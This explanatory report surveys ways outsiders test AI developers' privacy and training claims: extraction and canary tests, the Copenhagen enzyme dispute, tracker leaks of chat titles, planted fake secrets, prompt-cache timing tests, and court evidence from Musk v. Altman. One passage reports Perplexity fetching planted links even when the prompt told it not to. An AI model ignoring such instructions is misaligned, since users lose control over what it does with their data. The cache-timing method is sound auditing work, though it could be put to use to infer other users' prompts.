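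Writers can still test existing books by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. In its suit against OpenAI, The New York Times used passages that ChatGPT had reproduced from its articles. One begins with a Russian military unit secretly offering bounties for killing coalition troops in Afghanistan. The sentence could continue in countless ways, so a model that continues it exactly as the newspaper did has almost certainly trained on the article or a copy of it.

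Zhang and colleagues turn this intuition into a rough bound. Let *P* be the set of prompts that the accuser tries and *U* the set of plausible continuations. If the continuations are about equally likely, then

false positive rate ≲ |*P*| / |*U*|.

For example, suppose a passage is 50 tokens long and the model could plausibly have chosen between two tokens at each point. That gives 2⁵⁰ continuations, about a million billion. An accuser who tried 1,000 prompts would have about one chance in a trillion of getting the passage by luck.

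Some continuations are more likely than others, and nobody can count the plausible ones. After "1 2 3 4", almost any model will write "5 6 7 8". Legal boilerplate and famous quotations also make poor tests. The accuser should therefore use a long, unusual passage and a short prompt that reveals little of it. Zhang and colleagues note that the extraction studies that followed such rules reported no false positives. The accuser should also turn off web search, because a chatbot can look up a passage and reproduce it without having memorised it.

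Extracting a text from a model is strong evidence that the developer trained on it, but failing to extract it is only weak evidence that the developer did not. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise text without reproducing it, and that even determined attempts do not recover every text in a training set. They make this point when discussing laws that require developers to publish summaries of their training data, which outsiders can hardly check against the model. A developer can also train a chatbot to refuse requests to recite books. If an author tries a hundred prompts and gets none of their book's text, the developer's claim that it did not train on the book becomes only slightly more credible.

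### Testing a promise about chats

Many chatbots let users opt out of having their chats used for training. In principle, canaries are well suited to testing this promise. Other people don't normally read a private chat, so a number typed into one should not spread to other websites the way a phrase from a famous novel does.

A tester could open two groups of accounts that are identical except for the training setting, and type 100 random nine-digit numbers into each group, in ordinary sentences such as "my locker reference is ...". When the developer releases a later model, the tester ranks each number's loss against the losses of 999 alternatives in the same sentence. If the developer used none of the chats, about one number in each group should rank in the lowest 1% by chance. The chance of five or more doing so in a given group is about 1 in 300.

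| Top 1%, training allowed | Top 1%, training refused | What the tester can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | The developer trained on chats from users who had refused, deliberately or by mistake |
| 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 | Good evidence that it did not train on most of them |
| 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | Nothing about the promise, because the test did not detect training even where users allowed it |

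The accounts that allow training show whether the test works at all, as the trials with memory switched on did in Jarin and colleagues' study. A result like the one in the middle row would not rule out occasional use of chats from accounts that refused training. If the developer had trained on one in twenty of those chats, about two numbers would reach the top 1%, which is hard to distinguish from one.

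The result in the bottom row is the most likely. A developer may train on only a small share of the chats it is allowed to use, and it may remove anything that looks like personal data, such as a nine-digit number. If the number survives, it may appear only once among trillions of tokens, and models mostly memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. To make memorisation more likely, a tester can type the same number into many conversations. This doesn't affect the bound, which depends on how the tester drew the number, but software that removes duplicates may discard most of the copies.

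*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) studies the problem in a controlled experiment. The researchers added 4,000 short dialogues to a model's training data once each, and another 4,000 with a rare token attached. They then tested whether the model's loss distinguished these dialogues from ones it had not trained on. Because they knew exactly what the model had seen, they could measure how often such a test works. A tester outside the company doesn't know this and must rely on the accounts that allow training.

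Many products also don't show the probabilities needed for the ranking. A chat app shows only text, and an API may return probabilities for just a few of the most likely tokens, or for none. The tester can still ask the chatbot to complete the sentence, but that detects only strong memorisation. If training raises the model's probability of the correct digit from 10% to 20% at each of the nine steps, the full number becomes 512 times as likely and would probably rank first among 1,000 alternatives. But the chatbot would write it out only about once in two million attempts.

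If a chatbot did produce the number, that would be very strong evidence that the number was in its training data. The chance of guessing a random nine-digit number in a thousand attempts is at most one in a million. The tester should ask from a new account, since a chatbot with long-term memory could retrieve the number from an old conversation without having been trained on it.

A multiple-choice version doesn't need probabilities either. The tester shows the chatbot each planted number among nine random ones, in random order, and asks which completes the sentence. On 100 questions, a model that never trained on the chats would get about 10 right, and would get 20 or more right by chance about one time in 500. This test detects weaker traces than waiting for the chatbot to recite a number, but it still works only if the model retained something.

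According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), statistical methods can usually establish only that a developer trained on particular data. The paper proposes a way to prove that a developer did not, based partly on evidence recorded at each step of training. Outsiders could not use this method unless the developer produced that evidence. Cryptographic proofs of training also exist, but they require a lot of computation, and some work only for tiny models.

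### The Copenhagen dispute

In autumn 2026 a group of biologists had reason to wonder whether the AI developer Anthropic had learned from their chats. On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Each system combines a reverse transcriptase, a known type of enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template, with a neighbouring gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Anthropic compared the layout to CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, but does not know what the system does.

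Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had published nothing on them but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports Mestre's concern that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system.

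The statement about published work is consistent with everything Mestre says, because his team's work was unpublished. The statement about training is broader than a promise to respect users' settings, because it also covers chats from people who had agreed to training. An outsider can compare it with the privacy policies in force when Anthropic trained the model. If those policies allowed training on some chats, the denial could still be true, but outsiders would have reason to ask which versions of Claude it covers.

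Public evidence could settle who noticed the pattern first. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and related analyses in a private Claude account. If he published them with reliable dates, other biologists could compare them with the paper Anthropic posted on 11 October. The comparison would show whether the findings are "essentially the same", as he told CNN, but not whether one set of findings came from the other.

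To judge whether the overlap shows that Claude was trained on Mestre's chats, an observer needs to know how likely Claude would have been to find the pattern without them. Zhang and colleagues say outsiders cannot make this comparison. In this case, Claude would probably have found the pattern anyway. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and the repeats were visible in the DNA beside its gene. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases and narrowed them to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew about these systems. An agent searching that widely could have found the repeats without the chats, so the overlap is weak evidence of training on them.

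Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and acknowledges that he cannot demonstrate it. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggests. According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention but the authors directed the later analysis, which partly supports his view. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin also noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. An initial prompt that pointed the agents towards this enzyme family would favour Mestre's explanation, while a general request to look for unusual systems would favour Anthropic's.

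Mestre could also test Claude himself, because he has text that may exist nowhere else. Using a new account with web search turned off, he could give it the openings of distinctive passages from his drafts. If it completed several long passages word for word, Anthropic's denial would be very hard to believe, but if it completed none, that would prove little. Models seldom memorise text they have seen once or twice, and Claude could have learned a useful hint, such as where to look for repeats, without retaining any of the wording. He would also have to query the version that the agents had used, which may not be the one on sale. He could have run a more sensitive test if he had put random identifiers in the drafts before sharing them with Claude.

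These tests can't show whether Anthropic's biologists could read Mestre's chats. Evidence of that would be in the company's access controls and its records of who opened which conversations. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Mestre has decided to stop using Claude despite the denial.

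## Recording the data that chatbots send out

Mestre cannot see who opened his chats on Anthropic's servers, but he could have recorded all the data his browser sent while he typed them. Researchers use such recordings to check developers' claims about sharing data with third parties, meaning companies other than the chatbot's provider. Many of these companies supply trackers (advertising or analytics code that runs inside a website or app and sends out data about its users).

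### How a capture works

For *Tracking Conversations*, a team at the University of California, Davis, opened a new account with each of 20 chatbots, started from a clean browser and typed a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me". The prompt combines a health matter with a hint of location, and using it for every chatbot let the team search each recording for the same words. They chose Chrome because it does not block trackers the way Safari and Firefox do.

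Each request a browser sends has an address, headers (which include cookies) and often a body. The browser's user can record these requests before encryption hides their contents from everybody else on the network. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) counted an average of 540 requests per prompt across 25 general-purpose chatbots, of which 118 went to trackers.

Many trackers compress or encode what they send, so the Davis team first decoded the recordings into plain text. They then searched that text for the prompt, words from it, the chatbot's reply, and the chat's title, address and identifier. They also searched for the name and email address on the test account.

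Advertising code often sends a hash of an email address instead of the address itself. The hash is hard to turn back into the address, but the same address always gives the same hash, so an advertising company that already knows someone's email can hash it and look for a match. The researchers knew the email of every test account, so they computed its hash with eleven common functions, in upper and lower case, and searched the traffic for each result.

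Next they worked out who received each match by comparing the receiving server's registered domain with the chatbot's and looking up the domain's owner in public records. When ChatGPT's page sends data to another OpenAI domain, for example, no other company receives it. Finally, they checked whether the chatbot's privacy policy named the recipients.

A match, such as a long random chat identifier in a request to TikTok, is very unlikely to occur by chance. Mistakes are more likely in deciding who owns a server. Bekos and colleagues checked their decisions against two public lists of tracker owners, and at least one list confirmed 97.2% of them. Missed data is a bigger problem than false matches. The search would miss a tracker that encrypts its data with its own key or mixes a secret value into the email before hashing it, so a capture gives minimum counts.

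### How a chat's subject reaches a tracker

Most of the leaks come from ordinary website analytics working as intended. On a shop's website, a tracker reports the title and address of each page a visitor opens, such as a page for running shoes. A chatbot gives each conversation its own page and writes the title from the user's prompt, so a tracker there reports that title too. Grok gave a question about the first signs of Parkinson's the title "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", according to MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026).

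| Part of the request | Example | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" | The subject of the chat |
| Page address | An address ending in the chat's unique identifier | Which chat it was, and its full text if the link opens without a login |
| Cookie | A number that the tracker gave this browser earlier | Which browser it was, here and on other websites |
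| Hashed email, if sent | A fixed string of characters | Which of its own account holders it was |

Bekos and colleagues traced these steps inside the browser using a modified version of Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, that logs every operation a page's scripts perform. On eight of the nine platforms they examined this way, a tracker's script read the page's standard title field and then sent the contents to the tracker's owner. Meta's script got the same text in a different way.

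They also found which user actions caused the leaks. Some chatbots write the title only after the first reply, by which time the tracker may already have sent its report on the page. The tracker sends another report when the user opens a different chat. Six of the nine platforms leaked a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine leaked a title when the user returned to an earlier conversation. On Writesonic, even deleting a chat sent its title to Google Analytics.

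Chatbot sites can also expose more than the title. You.com put the prompt in the page's address, so every tracker that reported the address also reported the prompt. Genspark displayed a Google map in its answer and passed Google the whole prompt as the search term. Session replay tools, which record what appears on a user's page so that the website's owner can play it back later, can collect the conversation shown on the screen.

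### Three studies from 2026

*Tracking Conversations* found that 17 of 20 chatbots, all except Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, contacted at least one third party. Advertising companies accounted for the largest share of the connections. Fifteen chatbots sent a chat's address or identifier to a total of 29 outside destinations. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent the exact prompt and readable parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. ChatOn sent Clarity a sentence on which pharmacies sell pregnancy tests, along with the user's name and email, which were also on the screen.

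Between 6 and 20 May 2026, Bekos and colleagues ran tests from the eastern United States on 42 chatbot platforms, of which 25 were general-purpose and 17 were built for education, health or legal advice. On the general chatbots they asked about the weather, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist, and moved between the two conversations. They asked the specialist chatbots questions suited to their subject, such as one about immigration status. Twenty-one platforms sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word. The specialist chatbots did no better than the general ones, though people might expect more discretion from them. Eight of the 17 sent titles, compared with 13 of the 25 general ones.

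The researchers also asked whether a tracker could connect a chat to a named person. Of the 13 general chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. On eight, the same company received both the email and the conversation data. Six of these gave direct evidence of a link, because the email and conversation data arrived in one request or carried the same identifier. On the other two, the company would have had to guess the link from clues such as the IP address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the chat's title and the user's email to Meta and ByteDance in a single request.

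The third study covers fewer services under more conditions. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested nine services on the web and eight of them on Android. Most of the team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They ran the tests in Spain in May 2026 with health-related prompts (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). They varied the type of account, whether the user ignored the cookie banner, rejected cookies or accepted them all, and whether the user shared the chat.

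*KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that all nine chatbot services it examined contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent out data derived from the conversation, such as its address, title or prompt, or a screenshot. Paying for an account made no clear difference. Rejecting cookies helped on some services, but on four of the nine, trackers kept collecting data afterwards.

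Grok had some of the worst results. When someone opened a shared Grok chat and accepted cookies, TikTok received an image of the start of the conversation. The published example, which MacSouverain reproduces, shows a question about a biopsy result. TikTok could receive the image even if the chat's author had rejected cookies, because only the choice of the person opening the link mattered.

The Android apps contacted fewer advertising companies than the websites did, but more services that measure how people use an app. The apps showed no cookie banner, so accepting the terms of use turned on all tracking. Perplexity's app sent the messages of users without an account to Wingify, a company that runs A/B tests.

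| | *Tracking Conversations* | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 20 on the web | 42 on the web | 9 on the web, 8 on Android |
| Test conversation | One prompt | Two prompts, then moving between chats | Scripted health chats, some of them shared |
| Google's trackers inside Gemini | Not a third party | Not a third party | Third party |
| Chat titles, or prompt words from them, sent out | 4 of 20 | 21 of 42 | 3 of 9 websites |
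| Exact prompts sent out | 3 of 20 to Clarity | 9 of 42 | Grok, when the user shared a chat; Perplexity's Android app |

### Why the counts differ

Most of the gap between four titles and 21 comes from the choice of chatbots, since 12 of the 21 leaks were on platforms that the Davis team did not test. But the two teams also got different results for the chatbots they both tested. Nineteen of the 20 chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* are among the 25 general ones that Bekos and colleagues tested. Of those 19, the Davis team found four that sent third parties words from the prompt, and Bekos and colleagues found nine that sent titles. Only Manus, Kimi and Genspark are on both lists. Two of the six that only Bekos and colleagues found, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, let users chat with fictional characters. Their titles give the character's name, which a search for words from the prompt would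 not find.

Bekos and colleagues argue that a test with a single prompt misses leaks because many trackers collect a chat's title when the user reopens the chat. In their results, submitting a prompt exposed six of the nine leaking platforms, which suggests that a single-prompt capture has a detection rate, *d*, of about two-thirds. An observer who was 80% confident that a chatbot did not leak titles would be about 92% confident after a single-prompt capture found no leak. A clean result would justify more confidence if the test also included reopening an earlier chat.

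The single prompt does not explain every difference. The Davis team missed the titles that DeepSeek sent as soon as the user submitted a prompt. Bekos and colleagues found no prompts leaking from Genspark, SeaArt or ChatOn, the three chatbots that had sent Clarity readable text in the Davis team's study. Those companies may have changed their settings between the two tests, or the teams' search methods may explain the difference. Bekos and colleagues describe looking for the prompt as typed and as encoded in a web address, while the Davis team also unpacked compressed data, the form in which a replay tool may send its recordings.

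Each study had a different result for Claude. The Davis team saw Claude's website send a page title containing a word from the prompt to Intercom, which supplies the site's customer-support window. Bekos and colleagues do not list Claude among the platforms that leaked titles. MacSouverain reports that the IMDEA team did not see the site send titles, but did see it send Intercom the chat's address and the user's email. Each capture records one website on one day, often in a single session, and companies change their tracking code without announcing it.

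The three studies also define a third party differently, so they disagree about whether Gemini sends data to one. Gemini sends chat titles to Google Analytics. The Davis team and Bekos and colleagues disregard this because Google owns both, while Oliveira and colleagues count Google's advertising and analytics services as third parties even there. The narrower definition suits the question of whether another company learned about the chat, but a Gemini user might well care more about whether information from the chat reached a tracking business, which the broader definition covers. The Davis team's table appears to include Gemini among the 15 chatbots that sent chat identifiers to third parties, although the team found that Gemini contacted none. Without Gemini, the count would be 14.

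Results can also depend on where researchers run the tests and whether they accept cookies. Bekos and colleagues tested from the United States and accepted every cookie request, so their results don't show whether chatbots respect a refusal. The Spanish tests did include refusals. Rijo reports that 80.8% of third-party services stayed active after the researchers rejected cookies, though an active service does not necessarily receive data about the chat. On Claude, rejecting cookies stopped Meta's tracker and the data going to Datadog, which monitors software performance. Intercom still received the chat's address and the user's email, because Anthropic classifies Intercom as necessary.

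### Private chats

Seven of the 20 chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* had a private mode, like ChatGPT's temporary chats. The team repeated the test in each private mode and found that no third party received any content or identity information. Five of the seven still contacted third parties, but the only ones were Datadog, Mapbox and Google.

Private mode therefore protected users from tracking that its notices didn't mention. The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The team counted 178 pairs of a chatbot and a third-party domain in normal chats and 13 in private ones, but the 178 covers all 20 chatbots, including the 13 without a private mode. Those 13 chatbots include some of the chatbots with the most tracking, such as SeaArt and Genspark. They also include all three that sent conversations to Clarity, so the study cannot show whether a private mode would have stopped session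 replay.

The tests of private chats were also short. The team sent each chatbot one prompt and started recording when the private chat opened, so the recordings left out anything the site had sent when the user logged in. A tracker could still have learned that a particular person visited the chatbot that day. The results are good evidence that private chats usually expose much less to other companies, but seven short sessions cannot rule out an occasional leak.

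### Comparing the traffic with the privacy policy

All 20 privacy policies in *Tracking Conversations* disclosed that the company might collect and use data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or support. Eight described kinds of recipients without naming the third parties that the team had observed. Claude's and OpenRouter's policies named many of the third parties on their websites and described what each received.

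A vague policy is hard to contradict. If a company writes that it shares data with "analytics partners", any request to an analytics company is consistent with the policy, whatever the request contains. In IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), the researcher Guillermo Suárez-Tangil said that the policies his team read disclose the use of trackers and data sharing with "business partners", but never clearly state that the shared data includes users' conversations.

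Naming some recipients can mislead users more than naming none, because users would reasonably conclude that the list includes the important ones. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named specific third parties in their policies but left out Microsoft Clarity, which received the text of the conversation. Whether the omission makes a policy false depends on its wording, since a list introduced by "such as" is not presented as complete.

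Recorded traffic can be used to test some policy promises more directly. Bekos and colleagues found several platforms that said they did not sell user data or share it for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their pages collected chat titles or prompts. This is strong evidence that the platforms shared data with advertising companies, but it does not establish the purpose. A platform may have installed the tracker only to measure how well its own advertisements worked, and its contract with the advertising company may prohibit other uses. Bekos and colleagues do not identify the platforms that made these statements, so readers cannot compare the wording with the results.

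They suspect carelessness more than deceit. A company that copies the standard analytics setup from an ordinary website may accurately say that it counts page views and clicks, without noticing that a chatbot's page names reveal what users asked. A capture cannot show whether the choice was deliberate, but the same information is sent out either way.

### Whether anyone read the chats

A recorded request proves that the browser sent the data, but not that the recipient stored it, looked at it or used it to choose an advertisement. This limitation became the main objection to the IMDEA team's first results, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The team published them in May 2026 on a website called LeakyLM.

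The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, argued that the report was more dramatic than its evidence justified, and quoted its admission that the researchers had no evidence yet of trackers reading conversations. A tracker could read a chat only if the web address it received opened without a login, which was true only of Grok and some uses of Perplexity. For ChatGPT and Claude, ndurner wrote, the remaining issue was that they sent web addresses, titles, email addresses and technical data, which was a privacy concern but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense.

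The distinction is right, but some accounts of the research missed it. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Major AI Chatbots Leak User Conversations to Advertising Trackers* (2026) stated that all four chatbots had been "leaking sensitive user conversation data". IMDEA Networks had written that the chatbots were "potentially exposing data" about conversations, and called the findings preliminary. But ndurner's list of what remained includes conversation titles, and a title such as "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms" can on its own reveal the most sensitive part of a chat.

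In the later IMDEA study, the researchers placed test links inside Grok conversations. Cornelißen reports that over the following hours and days, the links received 70 visits from 70 different IP addresses in 14 countries. Somebody, or more probably some software, had obtained links that appeared only in those chats. This does not show that Meta or TikTok was responsible. Grok's chats were open by default to anyone with the address, so a search engine or another automated collector could have found them. A chatbot may also follow links itself. Perplexity fetched the researchers' links repeatedly, even when the prompt told it not to.

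A better test would plant a different link in each chat and vary which trackers could run. If only the links in chats whose addresses had been sent to Meta received visits, that would suggest that Meta had read those chats. However, a company could still read chats without following the links in them.

### How the companies responded

Bekos and colleagues reported that ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers that collected conversation data by the time the researchers checked again. The team notified the other platforms, and TheLawGPT then corrected its tracker's settings. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to their own staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving it.

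Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on 3 April, perhaps because of a lawsuit filed in the United States. ChatGPT's trackers have also led to lawsuits. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI added a notice about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the IMDEA researchers do not know whether their work contributed to the change. They notified xAI about Grok on 17 April and had received no answer when they finished their paper. Grok's chat links were still public on 10 September.

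These repairs are good for users, but they remove the evidence. Anyone who tests ChatGPT now might find no trackers collecting titles and wrongly conclude that the researchers were mistaken. A team that expects a dispute should publish its recordings, with the test account's details removed, so that others can repeat the analysis after the website changes.

### Traffic that a capture misses

A capture shows data only as far as the first server, and an ad blocker can't stop what a chatbot company passes on from there. If a user accepts cookies on Claude, the browser reports the user's actions to an Anthropic address, and Anthropic's servers relay them to eleven advertising platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, according to MacSouverain. The researchers inferred the recipients from a settings file that Claude's website loads into the browser, and did not observe the transfers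 themselves.

A settings file is decent evidence of what a company intends to send, and it can also help the company's case. This one, for example, listed the chat's title among the items to leave out of the data for Facebook. But the file does not establish what the servers sent, because Anthropic could have switched some destinations off or added others that the file does not mention.

Grok used a similar relay. The browser sent the chat's address and title to an intermediate server, which forwarded them to Meta and TikTok. The cookies attached to the request were a clue to this forwarding, because a server that didn't exchange data with TikTok would not need TikTok's cookie.

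Analytics traffic can also appear to stay within the company. Microsoft's Copilot uses Clarity too, but sends the data to one of Copilot's own addresses. The Davis team found identifiers for individual messages in this data, but no readable text. ChatGPT's page sent requests to ChatGPT's own address that contained fields belonging to Datadog and Statsig, two outside analytics services. *Tracking Conversations* counts these requests as first-party traffic because OpenAI's server received them. The fields suggest that the data was meant for outside services, but the recording cannot show whether it reached them.

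Counting third parties favors companies that hide or own their trackers. Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai all scored zero in the Davis study, so they would tie for first place in a ranking by number of third parties, but they scored zero for different reasons. Google and Meta run two of the largest advertising businesses in the world and don't need another company's tracker to learn what their users do. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, does not track its users, and it removes their IP addresses before passing their questions to the companies whose models it uses.

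### Following the data past the first server

One way to investigate what happens to data after it reaches an AI provider is to plant fake secrets and watch for attempts to use them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how security researcher HD Moore and his team did this for the security company Dragos between July and November 2026. They sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique fake secret, such as an unused web link or the access key to an empty Amazon cloud account. Moore sent each secret once, to one provider, and controlled the systems that would register any attempt to use it.

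Strangers opened the links and tried the keys. Faisal reports that three providers had been breached without knowing it, that resellers of AI services had recorded customers' prompts, and that some services had ignored privacy settings. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, adds that Dragos found evidence that companies on AI marketplaces, which resell access to models, gained unauthorised access to prompts.

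A login with a planted key is much stronger evidence of a leak than a visit to a planted link. The AI service itself might visit the link to answer the question or scan for malware, but no chatbot needs to log in to a stranger's cloud account to answer a prompt. Since each secret went to a single provider, the login also shows where the leak began, though the person responsible could be a subcontractor or an intruder rather than the provider's own staff.

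The leak could still have come from Moore's own computers. To rule that out, a tester can store a few thousand extra secrets alongside the ones used in prompts and never send them. If nobody uses the extra secrets and people keep using the others, the leak happened after the prompts were sent. The method also misses misuse that leaves the secrets untouched, such as a company keeping every prompt for years against its own policy.

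### Timing tests

The speed of a reply can reveal how a provider handles its customers' data. A language model has to process the entire prompt before it writes its first word. To save work, many providers temporarily cache the results and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text, which makes the second reply faster. If customers share one cache, a customer can find out whether someone else has recently sent a particular text by sending it and timing the response.

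Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested providers for this and detected caches shared between users at seven of them, including OpenAI. Such a test needs two accounts. The first sends a long random text. The second then sends the same text and a new random text of equal length, and records how long the model takes to start each reply. The text is random because another customer's request might already have put a common opening in the cache.

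Suppose a tester does this with 20 pairs of texts. If the accounts don't share a cache, the text that the first account sent should be faster in about half the pairs. It would be faster in 16 or more by chance only about once in 170 tests, and in all 20 about once in a million. If the tester sends the texts in each pair in random order, delays from a busy server affect both alike, so the tester doesn't need to know anything about the provider's hardware.

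A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the two accounts' requests may have reached different machines, each with its own cache, or network delays may have hidden the difference. The tester should therefore also have the first account repeat its own texts. If those repeats are no faster either, the test cannot detect caching, so it cannot show whether customers share a cache.

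A positive result shows that information passes between customers, but an attacker would learn little from it. The timing can only confirm a guess, so the attacker must already have the exact opening of the other person's prompt. That is unrealistic for a long personal message but more plausible for a form letter in which only a name or a diagnosis varies. A provider can remove the risk by keeping a separate cache for each customer, and an outsider can confirm the fix by running the test again.

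Measuring response times can reveal a provider's internal practice only when the practice affects those times, so it cannot show, for example, that a provider keeps deleted chats for too long.

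## Reading lawsuits and court records as evidence

Lawsuits can produce evidence that outside tests of a chatbot cannot, such as a provider's records of how long it keeps deleted chats. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, a stage called discovery, and a judge can order a provider to produce its records. Most of this material stays with the lawyers, but what they file openly in court or show at a trial becomes public evidence. It can include executives' emails and sworn accounts of private meetings.

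How much a court record proves depends on the stage of the case that produced it. An accusation in a newly filed lawsuit may have been tested no more than one in a press release, but news reports often describe material from any stage as having "emerged in court".

### What each stage proves

| Stage | What happens | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff, who is suing, sets out the accusations | That somebody alleges them |
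| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that the case fails even if the allegations are true | Whether the allegations, if true, could break the law |
| Discovery | The sides exchange documents and question witnesses in recorded sessions called depositions | Usually nothing, until one side files the material |
| Trial | Witnesses testify and face questions from the other side, and the judge admits exhibits | What the witnesses swear to and what the documents contain |
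| Verdict | A jury or judge answers specific questions | The answers to those questions |
| Settlement | The parties agree to end the case | The terms, if they are public |

Lawyers must make reasonable inquiries before they file a complaint, and a court can punish them for inventing facts. But a defendant generally cannot sue for defamation over a complaint, so an accusation carries less legal risk there than in a newspaper. The phrase "on information and belief" usually marks an allegation that the plaintiff suspects is true but cannot yet support directly.

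The defendant's written answer is just as one-sided. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, presented himself as a benefactor the company had betrayed. OpenAI (2025) replied in its answer and counterclaims that he had pledged $1 billion and never come close to paying it. Pleadings like these are most useful for details that readers can check, such as the amount Musk gave, which KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial put at $38 million.

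Several complaints may also amount to a single accusation. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states had coordinated, shared counsel and filed complaints with long identical passages. The suits show that eight officials thought the accusations worth pursuing, but they are not eight separate investigations that reached the same facts.

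When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. A ruling that a suit "may proceed" is therefore not evidence that the company did what the plaintiff alleges. Judges may dismiss a suit because the complaint is too vague or the law too narrow, so a dismissal is not evidence that the allegations are false.

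Testimony is stronger evidence because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. An oath does less to prevent errors caused by bad memory, and nothing to prevent a witness from sincerely repeating a colleague's false claim.

### Finding the files, and what stays hidden

US federal courts publish their files through PACER, an online system that charges ten cents a page. CourtListener, a free nonprofit archive, has copies of many of these documents, partly because PACER users can install a browser extension that uploads whatever they buy. Specialist trackers help readers find the right case. For example, the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) maps US copyright suits against AI companies and links to their dockets, the numbered lists of everything filed in each case.

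The docket is worth reading even when a news story has covered the case, because it shows what happened after the story ran. For example, the plaintiff may have withdrawn the complaint a week later.

Two kinds of court order keep material from the public. A protective order covers what the parties exchange in discovery, and lets a company mark documents as confidential so that the other side's lawyers may use them only for the case. A sealing order covers documents filed with the court. The public normally has a right to see these, so a party that wants them sealed has to give the judge reasons.

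Discovery can give lawyers evidence that outsiders can't get, without making it public. In January 2025, a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to give a dataset used to train GPT-4 to lawyers for a group of authors, rejecting its argument that this posed too many security problems, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The lawyers could then search the dataset for their clients' books instead of guessing from the model's outputs. The public would learn what they found only if someone included it in a public filing.

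Musk's case was much more open. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. The court also streamed live audio from 4 May, according to its notice, *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026). *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (Field, 2026) collected the exhibits for The Verge as they appeared. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused most of the sealing requests in one set of motions and let Musk black out a single sentence. She left the parties to first discuss how to treat Microsoft's proprietary documents.

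### Safety testimony in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk sued in 2024, accusing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission for profit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. OpenAI's safety practices mattered to the case because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that commercial goals had replaced the mission and that Altman was not credible.

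The most specific safety evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a video deposition played on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel.

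The headline's claim that Altman "lied" depends on three conclusions, and her evidence is not equally strong for each. She heard Altman's statement herself, so she is a good witness that he made it. She learned from Kwon that the lawyers had given no such clearance, so he would be the better witness on that point. She can only infer whether Altman knew his statement was wrong or had misunderstood the lawyers.

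AI Directory, a secondary source, reports that Murati sent the model to the safety board anyway. If so, the episode is evidence that the chief executive gave a false account of a safety requirement, but also that another executive caught it and the review took place.

Other witnesses described a release of GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it. Microsoft, which had tested an early version of the model there in its Bing search engine, first denied the account and then confirmed it to The New York Times in 2024. That admission, made outside court by the company that ran the test, is harder to dismiss than testimony from people who had fallen out with Altman.

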